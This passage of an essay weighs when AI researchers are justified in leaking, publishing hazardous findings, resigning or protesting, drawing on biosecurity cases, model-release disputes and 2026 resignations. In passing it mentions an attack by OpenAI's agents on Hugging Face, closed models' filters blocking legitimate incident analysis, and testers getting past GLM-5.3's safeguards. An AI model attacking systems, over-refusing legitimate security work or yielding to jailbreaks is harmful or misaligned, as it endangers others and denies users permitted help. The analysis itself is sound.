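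| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Only if the company has breached, or is very likely to breach, the Act | The company, competent authorities and, in some circumstances, the public | Applies from August 2026 under the original timetable |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Government bodies and people inside the company | Proposed |

None of these laws lists a private evaluator such as METR as a protected recipient. The researcher may think an evaluator would understand the test result best, but would have a better chance of legal protection by reporting it to the California attorney general. The report could suggest that the attorney general's office consult the evaluator. The researcher should speak to a lawyer before sending anything, since small differences in the recipient or the wording can determine whether a law applies.

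### Retaliation and accuracy

Retaliation by an employer is often hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

Studies give a rough idea of how common retaliation is outside AI. In *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the US Merit Systems Protection Board reported on a large survey of federal employees. About a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had experienced threats or reprisals. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that in 82% of cases where a named employee exposed alleged fraud at a large American company, the employee was fired, resigned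 under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

The first figure includes many minor reports that never became public, while the second comes from scandals large enough to make the news. A researcher who publicly accuses a leading AI company is closer to the second group. Speaking anonymously reduces the risk, but AIWI's cases include a report that OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT to compare leaked news stories with internal messages to find which employees had access to the information.

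Evidence on how often reports are correct is weaker. Annual figures from NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for employers, show that in recent years its typical customer has substantiated a little over 40% of the reports it investigated. Some of the rest may have been true, since investigators may have lacked evidence or been reluctant to find fault with their own employer. Many of the reports concern workplace behaviour such as harassment, which a witness can observe directly. Predicting that an AI model will cause serious harm is harder, so the rate for such warnings could be much lower.

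Even if 40% of researchers' warnings were correct, it would matter who received them. If researchers leaked 100 warnings and every leak forced a delay, 40 delays would be justified and 60 would be mistaken. If they instead reported the warnings to a body that acts on 90% of real dangers and 10% of false alarms, 36 delays would be justified and 6 would be mistaken.

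## When is it justified to publish research that colleagues think dangerous?

Of the four kinds of unilateral act, publication fits Bostrom and colleagues' model most closely. Several teams often work on the same problem, and any one of them can make the results public. Authors can retract a paper, but readers keep what they have learned from it. A confidential report to a regulator is different, because the regulator can check it and take no action.

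Authors can also try another journal if the first one refuses. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, points out that a dangerous paper needs only one journal to accept it. If each journal independently rejected a harmful paper 70% of the time, authors who tried three would get it published 66% of the time.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data, such as a nuclear weapon design, can create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without the details, because a capable team may need only to learn that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea, even one already in print, because attackers have countless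 options and can learn from a warning which to try.

Colleagues who object in public can add to the danger. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) warns that a public row about a paper draws attention to its contents. It also says that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme.

Asking colleagues for advice can spread the hazard too, because any of them could disclose the research. In a hypothetical case by Bostrom and colleagues, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

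Suppose a researcher wrongly favours publishing a harmful finding, but will go ahead only if every adviser agrees. Each adviser independently makes the same mistake 30% of the time, and has a 2% chance of leaking the finding whatever the group decides. With one adviser, the finding gets out 31% of the time. With three, this falls to 8%, but with eight it rises to 15%, nearly all of it through leaks. Requiring three advisers to agree would also block about two-thirds of the publications that would do good.

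A researcher can reduce the risk by describing the problem without its dangerous details, or by choosing advisers carefully. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish observe that telling one key researcher about an idea sometimes brings almost all the benefit of sharing it and avoids most of the risk.

### Rotblat and the atomic bomb

In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first vowed to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project.

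Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb. He had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

Nobody could object beforehand because nobody knew what he was considering. His change of mind was reasonable in one respect, because his silence offered much less protection if Germany was already working on a bomb. But he couldn't control what happened after he spoke. Although he told only a few colleagues, a government used the information to start a weapons programme.

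### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

In March 1979, the US government persuaded a court to temporarily block *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the article appeared in November.

The magazine's staff accepted that the article might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa acquire hydrogen bombs, but thought undermining nuclear secrecy was worth the risk. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the staff were right.

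One part of their argument seems weak, because readers could debate nuclear policy without knowing how the bomb worked. The staff did have a reason to include the mechanism, since working it out themselves showed that the secret was poorly protected. But they could have shown their work to a few independent physicists and published only the physicists' conclusion.

### The horsepox paper

In 2016, David Evans's team at the University of Alberta made a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. The drug company Tonix funded the work, hoping it would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but the same approach could help someone recreate smallpox, a related virus that killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it.

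Lentzos (2018) reports in *How do we control dangerous biological research?* that two leading journals rejected the paper. Scientists and public health specialists wrote to a third publisher, PLOS, urging it not to publish the paper. PLOS's committee on dual-use research, meaning research that people could use for good or harm, decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, and *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

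In an analysis quoted by Lentzos, the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis imagines 100 scientists who would each make horsepox if they judged, in good faith, that it would benefit humanity. If each had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding in favour, at least one of them would make it 63% of the time.

The real case may fit this model imperfectly. Nobody has shown how many other teams considered the experiment and rejected it, and Evans's team had a commercial reason to proceed. The journals fit the model better, since the most permissive of the three determined the outcome. But the first two may have rejected the paper for reasons other than safety.

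In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans defended publishing their horsepox synthesis. They argued that talented scientists didn't need a blueprint and that the work still required training and facilities few people have. They had obtained a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the synthesis paper. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, also expected such experiments to remain difficult after publication.

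Inglesby, however, quotes the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, who said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. The expected benefit was also in doubt. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz (2018) found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case even weaker.

The team may not have needed to make the virus. Inglesby reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said it would have shared its own sample. Lentzos writes that the CDC would not let the team use the sample commercially. Both accounts could be true if the CDC was willing to share the sample only for research.

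Even if the experiment was justified, publishing the full method is harder to defend. Esvelt (2018) suggests in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that the team could have reported how well the vaccine worked without saying where the virus came from. He adds that specialists already knew such viruses could be made, but news coverage of the paper explained the possibilities to everyone else.

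The protests had little lasting effect on Tonix. In January 2020, the company announced that it had synthesised another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that no one seemed to notice.

### Do defenders need the research?

Publication can warn people who would otherwise prepare for the wrong threat. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that the same change might help smallpox evade its vaccine. But according to Lewis and colleagues, some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs.

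This argument is strongest if defenders are numerous, hard to identify and able to act quickly. It is weaker if only a few laboratories could develop the drug, because the researcher could tell them privately. It is also weaker if defenders would need years to respond and attackers only weeks.

Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being found. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent anyone from using it to make the toxin. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. But the other laboratories didn't need the sequence to be public to correct the mistake. The case therefore supports letting independent experts check dangerous results more strongly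 than it supports publishing them in full.

### Will others find it anyway?

Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because somebody else would soon make the same discovery, but if so, publishing also does little good. How confident a researcher must be before publishing depends on who else would make the discovery.

Suppose the gain from a useful publication equals the loss from a harmful one. If attackers and defenders are equally likely to find the result soon anyway, the threshold for publishing is still a 50% chance that it will be useful, as it was when a colleague would otherwise have sent the same file. But if both are 90% likely to find it, publishing makes so little difference that a minor harm, such as breaking a promise to colleagues, could outweigh the benefit.

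If attackers are 90% likely to find the result but defenders only 20% likely, the threshold falls to 11%. If the figures are reversed, it rises to 89%.

Lewis and colleagues similarly distinguish sophisticated attackers from unsophisticated ones. The few sophisticated attackers probably already know an easily discovered fact, or will soon find it, so publishing it may mainly help defenders, but many unsophisticated attackers might never find it on their own. The claim that talented scientists didn't need the horsepox paper is only partly reassuring, because the paper might have helped less talented people.

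### GPT-2 in 2019

AI companies have faced this question since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI released only a small version at first, saying that people could misuse the full model to produce fake news or spam. Many researchers objected that the company was exaggerating the danger and preventing others from checking its work. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

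Two researchers from Brown University had already released their own model of the same size in August. A student, Connor Leahy, had also tried to reproduce GPT-2 and planned to release the result, but decided against it after discussing the risks with people including OpenAI staff.

GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, and the fears about it now look excessive. The nine-month delay in releasing the full model may still have been reasonable, since a precaution against an unlikely harm usually turns out to have been unnecessary. The delay also hindered researchers relatively little, because they could study the smaller versions in the meantime.

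### The dispute over GLM-5.3

A more serious dispute in 2026 concerned open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download, run and modify the model.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

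In August, the Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights for safety reasons. A researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed no Chinese AI company had publicly done this before. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work.

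Fasano and colleagues thought these protections were far too weak. In their simulated tests, attackers got past the protections 64% to 100% of the time, while the same methods failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers accepted that GLM-5.3 could help defenders too, but Z.ai can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

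Both companies had therefore accepted that a powerful model might need a delay, but they disagreed about what protections should be in place before the delay ended. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, so there is some reason to want independent confirmation. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, wrote that some people had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. He denied ever advocating a ban and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Jensen Huang, who argued for more open American models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI models use.

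There are also good non-commercial reasons for publishing weights. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, cites the argument that open models keep power from becoming too concentrated. It also reports that Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents because questions about the incident triggered closed models' security filters. So filters can obstruct legitimate work, and a list of approved users can leave out a defender who needs help urgently.

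Z.ai could reply that somebody else would soon have published a similar model. The timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes open-weight releases by at least eight developers since 2023. One company's restraint may therefore only delay such a release, but a delay can be valuable. Project Glasswing's members had about four months to look for flaws before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. They benefited only if somebody fixed the flaws they found, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to move the programme's support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them.

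In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab says it published its Inkling models after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a sensible test for one release, but a series of releases could each pass it and together add a dangerous amount of risk. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over the last, the total risk would rise by 63%. The company considers the comparison insufficient, and also assessed whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

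### Publishing less, later or to fewer people

A researcher whose colleagues object can often choose something between secrecy and full publication, such as sharing a result only with vetted defenders. Suppose the possible gain and loss from publishing are equal, and limited sharing would bring 80% of the gain and 10% of the loss. The researcher then needs a credence of just over 11% in their own judgment to share the result with defenders. Publishing it to everyone would add the other 20% of the gain and 90% of the loss, which requires a credence of 82%. A researcher with a credence of 36.5% should therefore share the result only with defenders, and one with a credence of 0.26% should keep it secret.

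| Choice | Objection it can answer | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Defenders are not ready | The danger won't shrink with time, or someone else publishes first |
| Redaction | The details would help an attacker | The idea alone is dangerous, or nobody can check the result without the details |
| Limited access | The wrong people would use it | A recipient leaks it, or defenders who need it can't get it |
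| Notice to affected parties | People would be exposed before anyone could fix the flaw | Nobody can fix it, or those responsible ignore the warning |
| Review by editors or outside experts | The authors are judging their own work | The review comes too late, or the authors can go to another reviewer |

Delaying publication works best when the delay lasts until a condition people can check is met, such as most users having installed a fix. Otherwise colleagues may fear that the researcher will publish on the chosen date regardless of what has happened, and the researcher may fear that colleagues will keep asking for more time.

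Redaction suits data hazards because the researcher can describe how serious a flaw is and give the full evidence only to people who need to check it. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* recommends taking as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard when demonstrating a weakness. Model weights are much harder to redact because the published file contains the dangerous abilities. Some researchers are trying to remove dangerous knowledge before release or make models resistant to tampering, but *Media Monitor* reports a recent finding that no current method withstands every attack.

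Limited access can widen as evidence accumulates. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model now available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, whereas its predecessor, Mythos 5, was open only to a small group of partners. Colleagues who distrust whoever chooses the recipients will still object, particularly if a company makes that choice and profits from it.

Warning the affected parties before publishing is most useful when they can repair the flaw. Security researchers often tell a software company first and publish after a fixed period, so that the company can't keep the problem hidden by doing nothing. Publishing after the same period could do harm if the flaw is in a model that people have already downloaded, since nobody can make them all install a repair.

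Outside review addresses a colleague's concern that the author is biased, but it has to come early enough to change the work. In 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier described at a conference how his team had made a dangerous bird flu virus contagious in mammals. A US advisory board later recommended against publishing this work and a similar study, but by then some of the sensitive information was already public. Inglesby argues that review should come before the experiment starts or receives funding. He also wants journals to explain their decisions, because PLOS never published its committee's deliberations about horsepox.

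Lentzos would require funders, scientists and publishers to prove that the research wasn't dangerous. Hardly any useful research on dangerous diseases could pass that test if applied strictly, and the test might have stopped other laboratories from checking the botulinum toxin. Under a lighter rule, journals would ask authors whether another journal had rejected the paper on safety grounds, and would contact that journal's reviewers. That would make it harder for authors to keep submitting it until they found the most permissive editor.

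Esvelt reports that his team consulted experts from several fields before describing a new form of gene drive, a way of spreading an engineered change through a wild population. The experts agreed that it would be hard to misuse because it spreads slowly over generations, scientists can easily detect it, and another gene drive can overwrite it. The team then published, partly because they thought people should have a say before anyone altered an environment they shared. If the experts had found a serious danger, the team could still have changed its plans without revealing to the public how to cause it.

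## When is it justified to resign publicly or protest?

A researcher who resigns publicly or joins a protest can warn people of a danger without revealing secrets or giving attackers useful information, and colleagues who disagree can respond quickly. These acts therefore usually require less confidence than a leak or a hazardous publication.

### Persuading people instead of deciding for them

A leak that forces a company to delay a release does so whether or not the danger is real. A resignation only gives the company, lawmakers and the public a reason to consider a delay, which they can reject. Suppose public warnings lead to a delay in 20% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it is a false alarm. With equal stakes, by the formula for reports to an official body, a public warning does more good than harm on average if the chance that the danger is real is above 33%.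 The threshold for the leak is 50%. If the chance is 30%, the average result on the scale used earlier is −0.40 for the leak and −0.01 for the public warning.

The threshold is lower only if the audience can tell real dangers from false alarms. If warnings brought about a delay 10% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the threshold would be 50% again, although a mistaken warning would do only a tenth as much harm on average as a mistaken leak. Researchers can help the audience judge by giving reasons that others can check and inviting colleagues to reply.

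The resignation alone is weak evidence that the danger is real. If each of the nine researchers resigned whenever they independently judged the danger to be real, at least one would resign in 96% of false alarms. An outsider who gave the danger a 50% chance of being real, and then heard only that somebody had resigned, should raise that estimate to about 51%.

Some people resign because they don't want to contribute to something they think is wrong, whether or not they persuade anyone. Colleagues' disagreement is a weaker objection to that decision, since the person who leaves bears most of the consequences. But not wanting to contribute doesn't by itself justify a public accusation.

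### How a warning can do harm

A public warning can frighten lawmakers into passing a bad law, or lead readers to despair or do something reckless. A mistaken warning can also make people less willing to listen to the next one. Suppose a warning now has a 10% chance of preventing a disaster if the researcher is right. If the researcher is wrong, the false alarm will reduce from 40% to 20% the chance that a better-supported warning next year prevents an equally bad disaster. The researcher should then be more than two-thirds sure before speaking now.

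Warnings stated as probabilities are especially easy to mistake for false alarms. Someone who warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe expects no catastrophe nine times out of ten, but if none happens, the public may still conclude that the person was wrong.

A resignation may also remove a critic from the company. Suppose a committee of five opposes a risky release by three votes to two. If one opponent resigns and the company appoints a supporter, the release goes ahead. The remaining staff would also appear more united than the original group, as in the earlier example of sixteen people judging a test result.

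### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they had to reach superintelligence before a less responsible rival.

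He told Axios that he feared pressure to race would lead Anthropic to cut corners (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and he did not accuse it of a specific violation. He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which is good evidence of sincerity, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

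Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

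Coxon and Hubinger both thought the danger was grave, so they disagreed mainly about what to do. Coxon left the industry, while Hubinger kept working on safety inside it. Hubinger's agreement supports Coxon's description of the risk much more than it supports his decision to resign. Hubinger could also speak publicly without leaving, which may be less safe at a company whose staff fear dismissal. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired say their former colleagues have that fear.

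The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). paddo later counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people had given similar warnings before. A warning doesn't become more accurate when more people see it, and a large audience makes a mistaken warning more harmful.

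The political response came quickly, but at first it was mostly statements and proposals. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, with ideas ranging from a mandatory "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. This is only one lawmaker's opinion, but it shows that the risk to credibility is real.

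The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The New York City Council's speaker asked Coxon to testify on 5 October at a hearing with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The council was considering bills that would give whistleblowers a share of fines, let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances and require outside checks on some systems, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

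Amodei called for a slowdown within days of the posts, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but Amodei had already signed the July petition. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Nobody can observe what would have happened if Coxon had stayed silent.

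### Joe Benton, Josh Engels and David Robinson

Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Engels worked on safety at Google DeepMind. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that both were joining METR to investigate cases where AI systems depart from human instructions or intentions. The article places their departures days after Coxon's, but Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says he had left two weeks before writing on 11 September. Coxon's posts affected only when Benton explained his decision to leave.

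Benton argued that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He wanted companies to publish more about how fast capabilities were improving, report near misses as well as accidents, and let independent assessors check whether their safety frameworks met minimum standards. A reader can support these demands without sharing his view that humanity may not survive.

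Benton cited the risk estimate of Hubinger, his former manager, to show that such fears were not fringe views inside Anthropic. The two chose different places to work on the same problem. Anthropic lost an internal critic when Benton left, but METR gained someone who knew how a leading company worked. Anthropic widened METR's access in October, but there is no evidence that Benton's departure led to this.

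Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He wrote that his colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the company was moving too fast from one launch to the next (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep a single human error from causing a disaster.

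OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. The week Robinson's essay appeared, the company shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests. That weakens any claim that OpenAI would launch regardless of test results. Robinson's broader complaint could still be right, since a company can stop one unsafe launch and still plan too hastily.

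Robinson gave readers a specific proposal to evaluate. By contrast, Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter that warned of a world "in peril" but gave almost no specifics. Landymore criticised the letter in *Doom and Gloom*. Sharma may have had good reasons for leaving, but outsiders could do little with his warning. A researcher bound by confidentiality can still say which kind of decision worried them and what the company should change.

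### The Center for AI Safety's statement on Anthropic

People can also dissent together. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

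A collective statement shows that more than one person holds an opinion, and it exposes each signer to less retaliation. But the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. As with the July petition, they agreed on the wording but not necessarily on the reasons. Some may have thought Anthropic was dangerous, and others that it was hypocritical. Many also had no access to Anthropic's internal evidence.

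Anthropic's best answer is that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If a less careful company would build the same systems a few months later, Anthropic's withdrawal would remove its safety research and influence but not the danger. On this view, a company can consistently call for everyone to slow down while refusing to do so alone, much as a country can favour disarmament treaties without disarming first. Anthropic has also supported binding rules. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei announced a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and the company planned to back it financially.

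This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy but a weaker one to the words "not a safe AI company", because the least dangerous competitor in a race may still be dangerous, and Hubinger himself said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Every company can also say that its rivals are worse, and each one that stays in the race adds to the pressure on the others. The argument would be more convincing if Anthropic said which commitments from competitors would be enough for it to slow down, and let outsiders verify whether it had done so.

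### When may protesters break the law?

Marches and petitions are normally legal, unlike most blockades. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. The people who commit it accept the legal consequences, which helps show that they are sincere and respect the law in general.

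Rawls thought civil disobedience was normally justified only against a substantial and clear injustice, such as denying a minority the vote, and only after ordinary political appeals had failed. He also thought that if many groups had an equally good case for breaking the law, they should coordinate, because respect for the law could collapse if they all acted at once. This resembles the advice for avoiding the unilateralist's curse, since each group has to consider what happens if others in its position act too. Rawls also asked protesters to consider whether the act was likely to achieve its aim.

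AI protesters will find it hard to meet the requirement of a clear injustice. Rawls was reluctant to extend civil disobedience to disputes over economic policy, because reasonable people disagree about such policy and judging it depends on speculative theories and a lot of statistical evidence. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem.

Protesters could reply that the injustice is already happening, because companies are exposing everyone to a risk of death without their consent. That argument doesn't require certainty about the forecast, and it is stronger when a company's own senior researchers put the risk above 10%. But whether imposing the risk is unjust depends on how large it is, what benefits come with it and whether stopping would reduce it.

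Kimberley Brownlee takes a more permissive view of protest in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012). She thinks civil disobedience can involve some force and need not be announced in advance, since notice may let the authorities prevent it. She cares more that people hold their convictions consistently, accept the risks of acting on them and try to engage others in discussion. She also defends a moral right to civil disobedience, which even mistaken people can have. Such a right could be a reason to punish a blockader leniently, but it wouldn't show that the blockade was a good idea.

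Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018), arguing that disobedience can be justified even if it is secret, evasive or offensive, and that people may sometimes have a duty to break the law to resist injustice or rescue others from serious danger. She objects to Rawls that demanding civility can protect an unjust system from the people it harms. She is right that rescuing someone can matter more than obeying a minor law. But a rescuer needs good reason to think that a person is in danger and that the rescue will help, which is what the researcher's colleagues dispute.

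### Hunger strikes and blockades at AI companies

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held another outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to do the same. Neither company met these demands during the strikes.

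A hunger strike on a public pavement need not break any law, so Rawls's conditions for civil disobedience may not apply. The company remains free to refuse, but a hunger strike puts more pressure on people than an ordinary argument does, because they may give in to save the striker's life without being persuaded. The strike shows that the striker is sincere but doesn't show that the forecast is right. Trazzi's demand for a conditional promise was modest enough to suit this kind of protest, because the promise would burden the company little if the danger proved exaggerated.

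Stop AI, a protest group that Reichstadter also belonged to, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times. Police arrested three of its members at a blockade in February 2025. That November, before the resulting trial, an investigator from the city's public defender's office handed a subpoena to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on stage at a public event.

Protesters in such cases sometimes plead necessity, arguing that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected this defence for protesters who break a law other than the one they object to. One of its reasons was that they can always petition Congress instead. The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, but its reasoning would count against someone who blocks a door to prevent a future AI catastrophe. A verdict would settle whether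 the protesters had committed a crime, but it would provide little evidence about how dangerous OpenAI's models are.

The blockades were public, and the protesters accepted the risk of arrest, as Rawls requires. It is much less clear that ordinary appeals had failed. The petition, resignations and hearings of 2026 suggest that lawful methods could still attract politicians' attention, though a protester might answer that this attention had not slowed the companies.

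A longer blockade also requires more confidence. Closing an entrance for an hour mostly attracts attention, and does little harm to others if the protester is mistaken. But a blockade that delays a model overrides everyone else's decision, just as a leak that forces a delay does, and requires as much confidence.

| Act | What others can still do | Confidence the protester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public resignation, petition or march | Answer it, ignore it or act on it | Relatively little, if others can check the reasons |
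| Hunger strike | Refuse the demand, knowing that the striker may be harmed | Enough to justify the danger to the striker and the pressure on others |
| Brief blockade | Return to work soon afterwards | More than for a march, because it interferes with people who disagree |
| Obstruction that delays a model | Little until it ends | As much as for a leak that forces a delay |
| Violence | Nothing that would undo the injury | No contested forecast is enough |

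### Does disruption help the cause?

Some evidence comes from climate protests. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 British adults taken before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have become supportive of Friends of the Earth.

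An increase of 2.6 percentage points is small, and there was no control group. A United Nations climate conference held at the same time may also have affected opinion. But experiments have had similar results. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested 2,772 people online and found that they supported a moderate group more when another group in its movement used radical tactics.

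The disruptive group itself may lose support. In the six experiments of *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), people supported a movement less when its members did things like block roads or damage property. A blockade of OpenAI might therefore make METR or a cautious lawmaker seem more reasonable while making Stop AI less popular. None of these studies concerned AI, and they measured opinions rather than what governments or companies did.

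Violence can do much more political damage. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted towards the Democrats by 1.6% to 2.5% in presidential elections. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but is otherwise unlikely to change votes. He found that the violence probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, though the estimate could be wrong if rain also affected the vote in other ways.

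### Why a contested forecast cannot justify violence

An attack on an AI company's staff would certainly harm its victims, while any benefit would depend on disputed predictions that the company's work is leading to catastrophe, that the attack would prevent it, and that no peaceful method would be enough. Even if the work were leading to catastrophe, the company could replace the people it lost, and rivals could continue the same research. The attack might also discredit peaceful critics and make companies more secretive. Self-defence normally permits force only when it is necessary to stop an imminent threat. Multiplying a tiny chance of success by eight billion lives doesn't justify an attack, since the attack might just as easily make extinction more likely.

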